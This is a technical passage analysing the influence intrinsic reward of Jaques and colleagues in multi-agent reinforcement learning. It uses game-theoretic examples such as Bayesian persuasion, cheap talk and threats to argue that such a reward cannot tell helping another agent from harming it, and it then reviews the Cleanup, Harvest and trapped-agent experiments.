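If an influencer always opens the gate, opening earns nothing and blocking would earn 2.54 bits, so a small amount of blocking would raise the average. Neither constant help nor constant obstruction therefore maximizes the influence reward. But the push away from them can be very weak in practice, because an agent learns only about actions it sometimes tries. Suppose the policy gives each action an adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The average push on the score for blocking is then $\pi(\text{block})\,[c(\text{block}) - I]$. This push is 0.158 bits when the influencer blocks 10% of the time, 0.024 at 1%, and 0.0025 at 0.1%, so an almost deterministic policy may stay that way for a long time.

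This could matter for the published runs. Jaques and colleagues raised the weight on the influence reward gradually, over between 20 million and 350 million steps. Before it reached full strength, agents could have learned from environmental reward to make some choices almost predictably. Where that happened, the influence reward would have pushed them only weakly towards variety.

### Channel capacity and empowerment

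The average reward reaches its maximum when shifting probability between actions can no longer raise it. Every action the influencer still uses then earns the same influence reward, $C$, so the average is also $C$, and every action it has dropped would earn $C$ or less. Information theorists call $C$ the channel capacity, which is the most information a sender can get through a noisy channel by choosing how often to use each signal. Here the signal is the influencer's action, the output is the influenced agent's response, and the response table describes the noise.

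The gate game reaches its capacity of 0.531 bits when the gate is open and closed equally often. Suppose we add a half-open gate, at which the influenced agent advances half the time. Its row equals the baseline, so it earns no influence reward and the best policy never uses it. On its own, the influence reward favours actions with extreme effects over ones with moderate effects.

The best mixture of blocking and opening can be uneven. If the influenced agent advances with probability 0.9 at an open gate but never advances at a blocked one, blocking has the more reliable effect. The optimum is then to block 54% of the time and open 46%, and each action earns 0.763 bits. An influencer at capacity will use whichever is more reliable, force or persuasion, somewhat more often.

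Empowerment is also a channel capacity, but with the agent's own later observations in place of another agent's response. Capacity can differ greatly from current mutual information. In the gate example, the capacity is 0.531 bits whether the influencer always opens, always blocks or tosses a coin, but the average influence reward is zero when it always opens or always blocks.

So an agent rewarded for capacity could be entirely predictable and still earn reward. One such reward is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent. *Reliably Re-acting To Partner's Actions With The Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) describes it as a measure of the potential influence between agents' actions and uses it to encourage agents to react to their partners. But capacity scores a situation rather than an action. An influencer at the gate gets 0.531 bits just for being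 there, so the reward does not teach it what to do with the gate. Capacity also stays the same when the payoffs are swapped or the actions are renamed, so it is no better than mutual information at distinguishing help from harm.

### When the reward becomes an entropy bonus

Suppose that each of the influencer's actions produces its own certain response, so that the other agent always advances at an open gate and always waits at a blocked one. The baseline probability of each response is then just the probability of the action that causes it, and the influence reward simplifies to

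$$c(a) = \log \frac{1}{\pi(a)} = -\log \pi(a)$$

The other agent no longer appears in the formula. The reward for an action depends only on how unlikely the influencer was to take it, and the average reward is $H(A)$, the entropy of the influencer's policy.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that keeps an agent exploring. Jaques and colleagues used one alongside the influence reward, with a separate weight. The entropy bonus rewards all randomness equally, but the influence reward leaves out randomness that the other agent doesn't respond to, such as the whistling, and discounts the rest when the response is noisy.

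The reward depends on how much of the influencer's unpredictability shows up in another agent's behaviour. All of it shows up only when the other agent's responses are perfectly reliable, which is also when the influencer has the most control.

### How much harm a helpful agent would do

Environmental reward can favour one action strongly. With $\alpha = 1$, the best one-step policy makes $e(a) + \beta c(a)$ equal for all the actions in use. When responses are certain, that means

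$$e(a) - \beta \ln \pi(a) = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a) \propto \exp\!\big(e(a)/\beta\big)$$

This is the softmax rule again, with $\beta$ controlling how random the choice is. If the influencer can help or harm, and helping earns it 1 point more of environmental reward, it harms with probability

$$\pi(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\beta}}$$

With an influence weight of 0.5 and rewards in nats, the influencer harms the other agent about 12% of the time, even though environmental reward alone favors always helping. Compared with always helping, it loses 0.12 points of environmental reward per step and gains 0.18 in weighted influence reward, a net gain of about 0.06.

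The percentage depends heavily on $\beta$ and on how reliably the other agent responds. The table adds the best weights from the published runs and compares fully reliable responses with the noisier ones in the gate game. The weight of 0.224 comes from the basic Harvest experiment, and 0.62 and 2.52 are the rounded Cleanup and Harvest weights from the fining-beam example.

| Influence weight $\beta$ | Harm, if responses are certain | Harm, with the 0.9/0.1 responses |
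|---|---|---|
| 0.224 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0% |
| 0.62 | 17% | 2% |
| 2.52 | 40% | 35% |

Noise in the responses makes a large difference at low weights. When responses are deterministic, the reward for an action grows without limit as the action becomes rarer, so some harm is worth doing at any positive weight. With the gate game's noisy responses, even the first act of blocking earns at most 1.76 nats (the 2.54 bits from before). If blocking loses the agent 1 point, it is worth doing only when the weight $\beta$ is above about 0.57.

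More onlookers raise the effective weight, because each one that responds adds its own influence reward. If the other four players in Cleanup all responded with certainty to the same action, a weight of 0.62 would have the effect of 2.48, and the share of harm would rise from 17% to 40%.

These one-step illustrations do not predict how often any trained agent harmed another. They hold the response table fixed, ignore later rewards, and assume a payoff gap of 1, which is a natural unit in these games because an apple is worth 1 point and firing the fining beam loses the agent 1 point. An influence reward of this kind also makes a selfish agent occasionally generous, for the same reason that it makes a generous agent occasionally obstructive. If harming earned the influencer 1 point more than helping, the percentages in the table would be for help.

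### Changing the baseline

The zero result depends on the design choice to weight the baseline by the influencer's own policy. Other baselines give quite different results. The table shows the average reward that three policies would earn in the gate game under each of five baselines.

| Baseline | Always opens (bits) | Always blocks (bits) | Opens half the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer's own policy | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
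| Equal weights on all actions | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Equal weights on the actions not taken | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Always "block" | 2.54 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Always "open" | 0 | 2.54 | 1.27 |

With equal weights on all actions, the baseline is (0.5, 0.5) whatever the influencer usually does. An influencer that always opens the gate therefore earns 0.531 bits each time. If the designer instead compares each action with blocking, the same influencer earns 2.54 bits each time. The second claim, that a deterministic policy earns nothing, is false for both baselines.

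A fixed baseline in fact removes the advantage of variety altogether. For any fixed distribution $q$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,D\big(p(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,q\big) = I(A;B) + D(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The left-hand side is a weighted average of numbers that don't depend on the policy, so no mixture of actions can beat the best single action. On the right-hand side, an influencer that always takes that best action loses the first term but gains at least as much in the second. In the gate game with equal weights, both actions earn 0.531 bits, so environmental reward alone decides between them. The influencer that earned 1 point more for helping would now always help, at any value of $\beta$.

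The reward can still favour harmful actions when the baseline weights all actions equally. Suppose the influencer has nine actions, of which eight leave the gate open and one blocks it. The baseline probability of advancing is then 0.811, and blocking earns 1.73 bits while each of the other actions earns 0.04. Because the baseline is fixed, blocking earns about forty times as much however often the influencer does it. An own-policy baseline would at least reduce the reward for blocking as the influencer blocked more often. Equal weights favour actions whose effects are unusual among the available actions, and in many environments most of an agent's possible actions affect no one.

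The formula still contains only response probabilities and a set of weights, so it doesn't distinguish helping from harming. With equal weights, constant help and constant obstruction both earn 0.531 bits. A baseline of "always block" gives 2.54 bits for opening the gate and nothing for blocking it. However, this baseline can still reward other harmful actions, because any action after which the influenced agent advances nine times in ten earns the same 2.54 bits. Opening the gate onto a pit that the agent can't see would therefore earn as much as opening it onto a safe path.

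Weighting actions by the influencer's own policy also has an advantage. If an influencer never takes an action, the influenced agent never learns how to respond to it, so that row of the response table contains whatever the agent's untrained network happens to produce. A network that models the other agents has the same problem, since it has no examples to learn from. Own-policy weights give such rows little or no effect on the reward. With equal weights, an influencer could keep earning reward for imaginary reactions to actions it never takes.

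### What the baseline takes as known

Weighting the baseline by the influencer's policy leaves it unclear whose view of the situation to use, because the policy's probabilities depend on the situation and the two agents may see it differently.

Suppose the influencer can see whether there are apples behind the gate, but the influenced agent can't. There are apples half the time, and the influencer always opens the gate when there are apples and blocks it when there are none. If the baseline is conditioned on what the influencer sees, the influencer's action is certain, so the baseline equals the actual response and the influencer earns nothing. If it is conditioned on what the influenced agent sees, the gate is equally likely to be open or blocked, so the baseline is (0.5, 0.5) and each action earns 0.531 bits. With this second baseline, if there were apples only one time in ten, opening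 would earn more than blocking because it would signal the rarer event. Opening would earn 1.786 bits and blocking 0.036, the same numbers as before with the labels exchanged.

So a deterministic influencer can earn influence reward under an own-policy baseline if it has private information that the baseline omits. The entropy bound still applies, but it uses the entropy of the influencer's action from the other agent's point of view.

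Jaques and colleagues' main formula weights each alternative action by its probability given the influenced agent's view. A later version also conditions on the memory in that agent's network. The proof in their supplement conditions more loosely on all relevant background variables, and where each agent models the others, the predictions take the influencer's own view as input. These choices give different quantities when one agent sees more than the other. Under the main formula, the influencer at the apple gate earns 0.531 bits. If the software takes the weights from the influencer's own view, it earns zero.

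The difference matters for the most appealing behaviour in the paper. In one Cleanup run, a single influencer moved only to go after an apple. When it moved, a neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer that there was one, and changed its plans. Jaques and colleagues compare this to a binary code. A code is most useful when the sender always follows it, which makes the sender deterministic given what it sees. Under the main formula, a perfectly reliable influencer would earn a good deal. With weights from the influencer's own view, it would earn less as its signals became more reliable, so it would do better to send a false one occasionally.

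Software would naturally use the influencer's own view, because the policy network takes that view as input and outputs the required probabilities directly. Finding the probabilities given the other agent's view would require averaging over every scene that looks the same to that agent. The documentation of the released code doesn't show which view was used. The README for *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) includes a command for training agents that model one another, but no explanation of how the baseline weights its alternatives. It also shows learning curves only for PPO, whereas the paper used A3C, a different training algorithm that the README lists as untested, so even a clear answer from this code might not describe the published runs.

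### Baselines in later methods

Several later methods have moved away from own-policy weights, usually for reasons unconnected with harm.

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) propose PIMAEX, a reward that encourages agents to influence one another in ways that make unfamiliar states more likely. It measures influence through messages, with either KL divergence or pointwise mutual information. The alternatives are drawn uniformly from every message except the one the agent sent, as in the third row of the baseline table. An agent that always sends the same message can therefore keep earning reward, provided that its listener would react differently to the others. Untrained responses are most worrying here. A blocked gate stops even an agent that has never seen one, but a message nobody has ever sent has no meaning, so the listener's reaction to it is an arbitrary product of its network.

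Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for the mutual information between its action and another agent's next state, given the agent's own situation. They score the situation instead of individual actions because, for example, a robot directly in another robot's path strongly influences that robot whatever action it takes. They draw the actions from a uniform distribution instead of the agent's policy, and justify this with a lemma about policies that give every action some probability. If the other agent's next state depends on the action under one such policy, it does under all of them. A deterministic policy doesn't meet the lemma's condition, and the mutual information under it is zero.

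In the gate game, this method would give the influencer 0.531 bits for being at the gate, whether it opened or blocked the gate. The method resembles empowerment, but it uses equal weights instead of searching for the best ones. Their printed formula for the averaged response contains $\pi$, which they use both for the agent's policy and for the distribution they substitute for it, so the formula alone doesn't rule out own-policy weights. However, the text specifies the uniform distribution, and one of their experiments compares it with drawing the actions from stored experience, a mixture of the agents' past policies. In that experiment, a pursuit game with five predators, the method did significantly worse with actions from stored experience. All the agents in that game share one reward, so the result supports uniform weights as an aid to teamwork but isn't evidence about harm.

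*MAGIC* also samples alternative actions without using the policy's probabilities. It draws them from the valid actions, 64 at a time in the main experiments, and redraws any that match the action the agent took. An agent that always gives way to a teammate therefore keeps a positive score as long as the alternatives would have sent the teammate somewhere else. The method needs its gate because this score is a distance between predicted futures and so is never negative.

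*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* still uses own-policy weights, so a deterministic agent should again match its own average and earn nothing.

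## Whether freedom to ignore a message protects against harmful influence

An agent that blocks a gate takes away something the other agent could have done. Sending a message doesn't remove any options, because the listener can ignore it and carry on as before. Jaques and colleagues therefore argued that influence through messages can't be non-cooperative, although influence through actions can be.

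Their argument has two premises. First, the listener doesn't have to act on a message, so it can ignore messages that contain nothing of value. Second, the listener's action policy learns only from environmental reward, so the listener will change its plans only if a message helps it earn more of that reward. From these premises, they hypothesize that influential communication "must provide useful information to the listener".

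If this argument is right, a reward that doesn't distinguish helping from harming does no damage when the listener can ignore messages. The formula would still omit the listener's payoffs, but the listener's own training would account for them, because the listener would learn to vary its response only with messages that help it.

### The communication experiment

To test this, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent two policies, one for acting and one for choosing a symbol to send at each timestep. The symbols initially had no meaning, and each agent received the others' symbols as input at the next timestep. They trained the action policy on environmental reward alone and the message policy on the usual weighted sum $\alpha e + \beta c$, with $c$ now measuring the influence of symbols instead of actions.

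The influence-rewarded groups earned a collective reward (the sum of the five agents' environmental rewards) of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest. Ordinary learners with no message channel earned 89 and 485, and the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues earned 275 and 750. The most informative comparison is with agents that had the same channel but learned their message policy from environmental reward alone. The influence-rewarded groups learned faster than these agents and earned significantly more for most of training. The symbols sent by the agents trained without the influence reward had almost no relation to what listeners did next.

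In Cleanup, the best setting of $\alpha$ for the message policy was zero, so the speaker's messages earned it only influence reward. The speaker is rewarded when the listener reacts, whatever the reaction is, so it has no reason to mislead the listener for gain. That makes Cleanup a favourable case for the free-listener argument. In Harvest, the best value was 1, so the message policy was also rewarded for the apples the speaker collected.

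Jaques and colleagues also found that an agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of timesteps. They took this to mean that listeners pay attention only when it benefits them. But the influence reward is higher for rarer actions, which could produce the same pattern. An influencer that opens the gate in 90% of timesteps has above-average influence only in the other 10%, when it blocks, even though the other agent responds to the gate every time.

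### The correlation between being influenced and doing well

The most direct evidence for the argument is that agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more environmental reward. Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions, which differed in training settings and random seeds, and found a correlation between influence and reward of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

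Better training could raise both influence and reward. Jaques and colleagues varied the weight of the entropy bonus, among other settings. If the weight is too high, an agent's actions stay close to random, so it gathers few apples and its action probabilities barely respond to any input, including messages. An agent trained with a better setting gathers more apples and responds more sharply to its inputs. Across enough runs of both kinds, influence will correlate with reward even if no message helped any agent. Jaques and colleagues normalized both quantities, but they do not say whether they did so within each run, which would have removed differences between runs.

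Comparing agents with one another can also mislead. An extortionist does best by targeting agents with plenty to lose, so the most influenced agents could be the richest and still be poorer than if they had been left alone. A cleaner test would scramble a trained group's messages and see whether the listeners' rewards fall.

The comparison of whole groups is better evidence than the correlation because it compares groups with influential messages with groups that mostly ignored messages. It suggests that the messages helped on balance in these two games, but it can't rule out that some messages harmed some listeners.

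Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose its influence as listeners learned to ignore it. They add that this may not hold in one-off encounters.

### What a rational listener is guaranteed

The free-listener argument resembles a standard result about decisions. The teaching site Game Theory 101 explains informally that more information is never worse when there are no other strategic players, because a person can ignore whatever is unhelpful.

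To see why, let $s$ be the unknown state of the world, $m$ the message, and $u(b,s)$ the listener's payoff from action $b$. A listener that knows how messages are produced can choose the best action for each message, and

$$\sum_m p(m)\,\max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,s)\,|\,m] \;\ge\; \max_b \sum_m p(m)\,\mathbb{E}[u(b,s)\,|\,m] = \max_b \mathbb{E}[u(b,s)]$$

The left-hand side is the listener's expected payoff if it responds to messages as well as it can. The right-hand side is its best expected payoff with no messages. The listener can always choose the same action after every message, so if it responds as well as it can, it won't do worse on average by listening. A particular message may still lead to a bad result by chance.

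However, the sign is $\ge$, so a message can change a perfectly rational listener's behaviour a great deal without doing the listener any good. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

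Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

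The table adds what the prosecutor would earn from an influence reward, which here is the mutual information between the report and the verdict.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right | Average influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
| Reveals the truth | 30% | 100% | 0.881 bits |
| Prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% | 0.971 bits |
| Points to guilt half the time, including for all the guilty | 50% | 80% | 1 bit |

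The prosecutor's best investigation changes 60% of the verdicts but leaves the judge no more accurate than she would be without the report. It also earns more influence reward than an investigation that always revealed the truth. A speaker that cared only about influence would choose an investigation that pointed to guilt half the time, because a report is least predictable when both results are equally likely.

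These figures use a baseline conditioned on the judge's view. If the baseline is conditioned on the prosecutor's view instead, truthful reports earn no reward and the prosecutor's best investigation earns 0.69 bits, all of it from the innocent defendants whose results vary.

Even under ideal conditions, the freedom to ignore a message guarantees only that influence won't lower a rational listener's expected payoff. The influence may still provide nothing useful, and a speaker can earn more by telling the listener less.

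### Speakers with interests of their own

The prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, but the speaking agents in Cleanup and Harvest are not bound by such a rule. Their messages are closer to what economists call cheap talk, where a speaker can say anything and sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs. According to the 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a speaker whose interests diverge from the listener's may send messages that raise its own reward and lower the listener's, which gives the listener a reason to stop paying attention.

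*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much information a speaker conveys when its interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In the model, the speaker gives only a vague report, which places the truth within a range. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of course notes, covers a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose an apple lies somewhere on a path from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely, and only the speaker can see it. The listener wants to stop at the apple, but the speaker wants the listener to stop 0.1 further along. Each loses the square of the distance between where the listener stops and where it wanted the listener to stop.

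Exact reports aren't stable, because if the listener believed them, the speaker would add 0.1 to each. But the speaker can stably use a vaguer code that reports only whether the apple is below or above 0.3. The listener then goes to the middle of the reported range, at 0.15 or 0.65. When the apple is exactly at 0.3, the speaker wants the listener at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by moving the boundary. The listener's average loss falls from 0.083 without messages to 0.031. If the speaker wanted the listener to stop 0.25 or more beyond the apple, no informative code would be stable.

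An influence reward could help this listener, because it gives the speaker a reason to send messages worth using. The code with its boundary at 0.3 gets a reward of 0.881 bits. A speaker rewarded only for influence would move the boundary to 0.5, which would raise its reward to 1 bit and lower the listener's average loss to 0.021. This may be part of what happened in the communication experiment, where speakers that learned from environmental reward alone sent symbols that listeners barely used.

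When interests are completely opposed, as in a zero-sum game, Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium gives both players the payoffs they would get if messages were meaningless. But interests can conflict in other ways. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated random games between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes one of three equally likely states and sends a signal, and the receiver then picks one of three actions. They measured common interest by how similarly the two players ranked the actions in each state, and used a computer search to find equilibria in which the receiver's actions carried information about the state.

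The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It was small but not zero even when the players ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that this happens in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and their model does not include repeated play.

One of their examples shows again that a sender can influence a receiver without benefiting it. Because of the signals, the receiver's actions share 0.67 bits of information with the state, out of a possible 1.58, and the sender's influence over those actions is 1 bit. Yet the payoffs give the receiver an average of 3.33 points, exactly what it would get by ignoring the signals and always choosing its safest action.

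Experiments with learned communication have rarely put the speaker and the listener on opposing sides. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), one agent asks questions about a hidden object, its partner answers, and each pair competes with other pairs. Competition made useful languages appear faster and improved accuracy, but each message went to a teammate who shared the speaker's goal. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, describes a game of hidden roles in which agents had to work out whom to trust. The communicating agents could beat their opponents despite deception, but the designers wrote the communication actions by hand, so the result is weak evidence about messages that agents learn. Neither experiment used an influence reward.

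### A listener with a mistaken model

The guarantee assumes that the listener knows how messages are produced. Suppose the judge believes that every investigation reveals the truth, but the prosecutor decides what to report by tossing a coin. The judge convicts on heads and acquits on tails, so she is right half the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored the report. The prosecutor earns one bit of influence reward, which is more than he would earn by telling the truth.

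A judge who kept track of her mistakes would eventually stop listening. The protection that Jaques and colleagues describe therefore depends on the listener learning at least as fast as the speaker changes. Both agents were learning during their training, so a misleading code would gradually lose its influence. If a designer stops training the listener but keeps training the speaker, the listener can no longer learn to ignore a misleading code. The same problem arises in the one-off encounters that worried Jaques and colleagues, when a listener meets an unfamiliar speaker that uses the old symbols differently.

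Even a trained listener can be harmed by a message it was free to ignore. It has learned what symbols meant on average during training, and it cannot check what a particular speaker means by them until it has acted and seen the result.

### When other agents react too

Information can also harm a listener whose model is perfect, because other agents hear the message and change what they do. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of games in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody.

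Alonso and Câmara (2016) prove in *Persuading voters* that a politician can design a public test of a policy whose results win over different groups of voters in different cases, and that a majority of voters may end up strictly worse off. In an invented example, three agents vote on a proposal that needs two votes to pass. In each of three equally likely states, the proposal gives two agents 1 point each and takes 3 points from the third, with a different loser in each state. If the proposal fails, everyone gets 0.

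Without information, each agent expects to lose a third of a point if the proposal passes, so they all vote no. If a speaker truthfully announces the state, the two winners vote yes, the proposal passes every time, and every agent loses a third of a point on average. The speaker earns 0.918 bits of influence reward for each listener, or 2.75 bits in total.

Every agent in this example is free to ignore the announcement, but an agent that does so alone ends up worse off. If it always votes no, it blocks the proposal in the two states where it would have won, and the proposal passes only in the state where it loses. Its average loss grows from a third of a point to a full point. To avoid this, the agents would need to agree to ignore the speaker together, and each would be tempted to break the agreement whenever it stood to win.

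Having private information does not make voters safe either. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) shows that in a large election, someone who gives such voters additional information can bring about any outcome they like in each state of the world, in at least one equilibrium.

Ruling out such cases requires a strong condition. *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) shows that unless one outcome is best for all the players, there is a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player does better when there is less information. Cleanup has no such outcome, since each agent would most like the others to do the cleaning.

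### Threats

The clearest counterexample needs only one listener, and both premises can hold. Suppose an agent is about to gather 5 apples when a speaker sends it a symbol. In the past, after sending this symbol, the speaker has reliably fired a beam at anyone who stayed, fining them 50 points.

| | Listener stays | Listener leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | +5 | 0 |
| Threat, carried out if the listener stays | −45 | 0 |

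The listener is free to stay, and its action policy is trained only on environmental reward. Leaving is its best response to the threat, 45 points better than staying, so training will teach it to leave. It still ends up 5 points worse off than if the speaker had never threatened it. The speaker earns the same influence reward as it would for a helpful message that the listener obeyed equally reliably.

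The proof fails here because it assumes that the listener's payoff depends only on the state and its own action. A listener that ignores an ordinary message gets what it would have got without one, but ignoring this message gives it −45 instead of +5, because the speaker acts differently after sending a threat. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly forbid the sender to affect the receiver's payoffs, and models of cheap talk exclude such effects by definition.

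The message does contain useful information, in a sense. If the speaker were going to fire at anyone who stayed, whether or not it had sent the symbol, the symbol would be a warning and would save the listener 45 points. If the speaker fires only at listeners who stay after receiving the symbol, the symbol is a threat, because sending it creates the danger. The listener leaves in both cases, so the influence reward does not distinguish a warning from a threat.

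A threat doesn't have to be very reliable to work. If the speaker fires with probability $p$ when the listener stays, staying is worth $5 - 50p$ on average, so the listener should leave whenever $p$ is above 0.1. Firing takes 1 point from the speaker, so at $p = 0.1$ the speaker loses an average of only 0.1 points if the listener stays. That is very little compared with the speaker's gain if the listener's departure leaves it 5 apples.

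Repeated encounters protect the listener against lies but make threats more effective. In a one-off encounter, firing at a listener that has already eaten the apples loses the speaker a point and gains it nothing, so a listener that understands this can safely stay. If the two will meet again, the listener may learn from a single shot to leave next time.

The listener would be better off if it couldn't receive messages and the speaker knew this, because the speaker would then gain nothing by threatening it and would have no reason to waste a point on firing. Being free to ignore messages doesn't give the listener the same protection, since the speaker can still expect it to receive them. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the general pattern that, in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move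 hurts the second player.

The communication experiment removes one incentive to threaten, because only the message policy received influence reward and an agent earned none directly for firing the beam. But the action policy could still learn to fire if driving others away brought the agent more apples. The message policy would then earn influence reward for announcing the shots, even with $\alpha$ set to zero. Jaques and colleagues don't report how often their speaking agents fired, or which messages preceded the shots.

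## Experiments in which the influence reward went with cooperation

Jaques and colleagues found that groups trained with the influence reward cooperated better than groups trained without it, although nothing in the formula favours cooperation. The evidence comes from Cleanup and Harvest, plus one small test with an agent trapped in a box.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents play on a grid for 1,000 timesteps. The playable area is 25 by 18 squares in Cleanup and 38 by 16 in Harvest, according to *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018). Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. It can move, turn and fire the fining beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from any agent it hits. Hughes and colleagues included the beam because costly punishment matters a great deal in human dilemmas of this kind.

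In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste collects in the aquifer, and above a certain level of waste they don't grow at all. Every episode starts with waste just above that level, so no apples appear until an agent has cleaned up some of it. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans.

In Harvest, which has no cleaning, an apple grows back faster when there are more uncollected apples near it, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent gains by taking the last few apples before someone else does, while the group gains if everyone leaves them.

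To check that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect and trained the rest of their behaviour as usual. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse patches. They then drew Schelling diagrams, which plot what one agent earns by cooperating or defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. Both games met their definition of a social dilemma.

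People playing Cleanup face the same temptation. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed less than the rest of their group earned more than the others. A defector whose companions all cooperated earned 465.5 on average, compared with 372.2 for a member of a fully cooperative group.

### The basic and model-of-others experiments

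In the basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained groups with one to four influencers, using centralised training. They compared these groups with plain learners, which received only environmental reward. They also trained groups whose agents could observe one another's actions, even outside their normal field of view, but received no influence reward. They needed this second comparison because an influenced agent has to know what the influencer did, and the extra information might help by itself. It did help, but the groups with the influence reward eventually scored significantly higher in both games.

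In the model-of-others experiment, each agent calculated its influence reward from its own predictions. The comparison agents had the same prediction network, trained the same way, but received no influence reward. Again, the network alone gave some improvement over plain learners, and adding the influence reward gave more.

Jaques and colleagues searched randomly through training settings for each kind of group and reported the results of the best one, averaged over five runs that differed only in random seed. The table gives the final collective reward. The figures for inequity-averse agents come from Hughes and colleagues' earlier work.

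| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Influence reward, basic | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence reward, model of others | 392 | 588 |

Agents trained with the influence reward scored higher than plain learners in all four comparisons, by factors of between 1.2 and 4.4. The results against inequity aversion are mixed. The model-of-others version scored higher in Cleanup and lower in Harvest, while the basic version did the opposite. Jaques and colleagues write that agents with influence beat the earlier scores of 275 and 750, but no single version beat both. But the influencers, unlike the inequity-averse agents, could not observe everyone's rewards, so even matching those agents is a respectable result.

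In the best basic run in Cleanup, which had one influencer, the influenced agents also received the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues tried this option because their software was already centralised, and they found that it sometimes helps. An influenced agent with this extra reward gains by reacting strongly to the influencer, whether or not the reaction gets it any apples. So this run, which scored 190, isn't a clean test of what happens when one agent seeks influence and the others respond in their own interest. Neither the best basic run in Harvest nor the model-of-others runs used this option.

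### The influencer that stood still

Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups to find out how the influence reward had led to cooperation. One recording shows the influencer that moved only to fetch apples, the earlier example of private information. It stayed still while the other agents wandered about waiting for apples to grow.

The influencer's movements signalled to neighbours when there were apples, and Jaques and colleagues also describe a moment when it signalled that there were none yet. A neighbour had been cleaning the river and couldn't see whether any apples had grown as a result. The influencer, which could see the whole apple patch, gave the signal by turning away from it. Jaques and colleagues report a similar effect in Harvest, and compare the behaviour to the dance that honeybees use to tell one another where food is.

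Signalling that there are no apples clearly helps a cleaner, which can carry on cleaning instead of making a wasted trip. Signalling that there is an apple is less clearly helpful, because the influencer is already on its way to eat it. The signal is useful if there are more apples nearby, but if there is only one, the neighbour may walk over for nothing. The influencer earns the same reward for changing the neighbour's plans in either case.

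These examples were also picked from high-scoring groups. Recordings of such groups are more likely to show helpful signals than obstruction, because a group whose members obstructed one another would probably not have scored highly. Jaques and colleagues don't say how often the signals occurred or how many groups used them.

### The trapped agent

The trapped-agent test is the most direct demonstration of help. One agent starts inside a closed box. The other is outside, with an unlimited supply of apples and an action that opens the box. Opening it earns no environmental reward and takes a timestep that the outside agent could have spent eating.

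Once its policy had settled, a plain learner opened the box in 0% of play-throughs. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few timesteps. In one play-through that Jaques and colleagues plotted, the influence reward spiked when the agent opened the box at the second timestep. They conclude that the reward works as expected, by encouraging an action with a strong "and in this case, prosocial" effect on the other agent.

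The test shows that the influence reward can make a selfish agent do something generous that it would otherwise never do. But the influencer's only special action was to release the other agent, so the test couldn't show whether the reward would also encourage it to shut a free agent in. Jaques and colleagues report no test in which the influencer could do that.

A mirror test would start with both agents free and let the influencer shut the other in the box. It would be better to use a door that the influencer can open and close as often as it likes than one that closes for good. Permanent closure might make the reward look better than it is, because a permanently confined agent, like a disabled one, has little left to respond to. With a door that reopens, the formula implies that the influencer should keep using it, as it would the gate.

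The size of the spike also depends on how predictable the influencer was. A fully predictable action gets no influence reward under an own-policy baseline, so the spike suggests that the influencer still had a fair chance of acting differently at that timestep. This might be why it left the box closed in 12% of trajectories, although imperfect training would explain that just as well.

### Why a sign-indifferent reward might still produce cooperation

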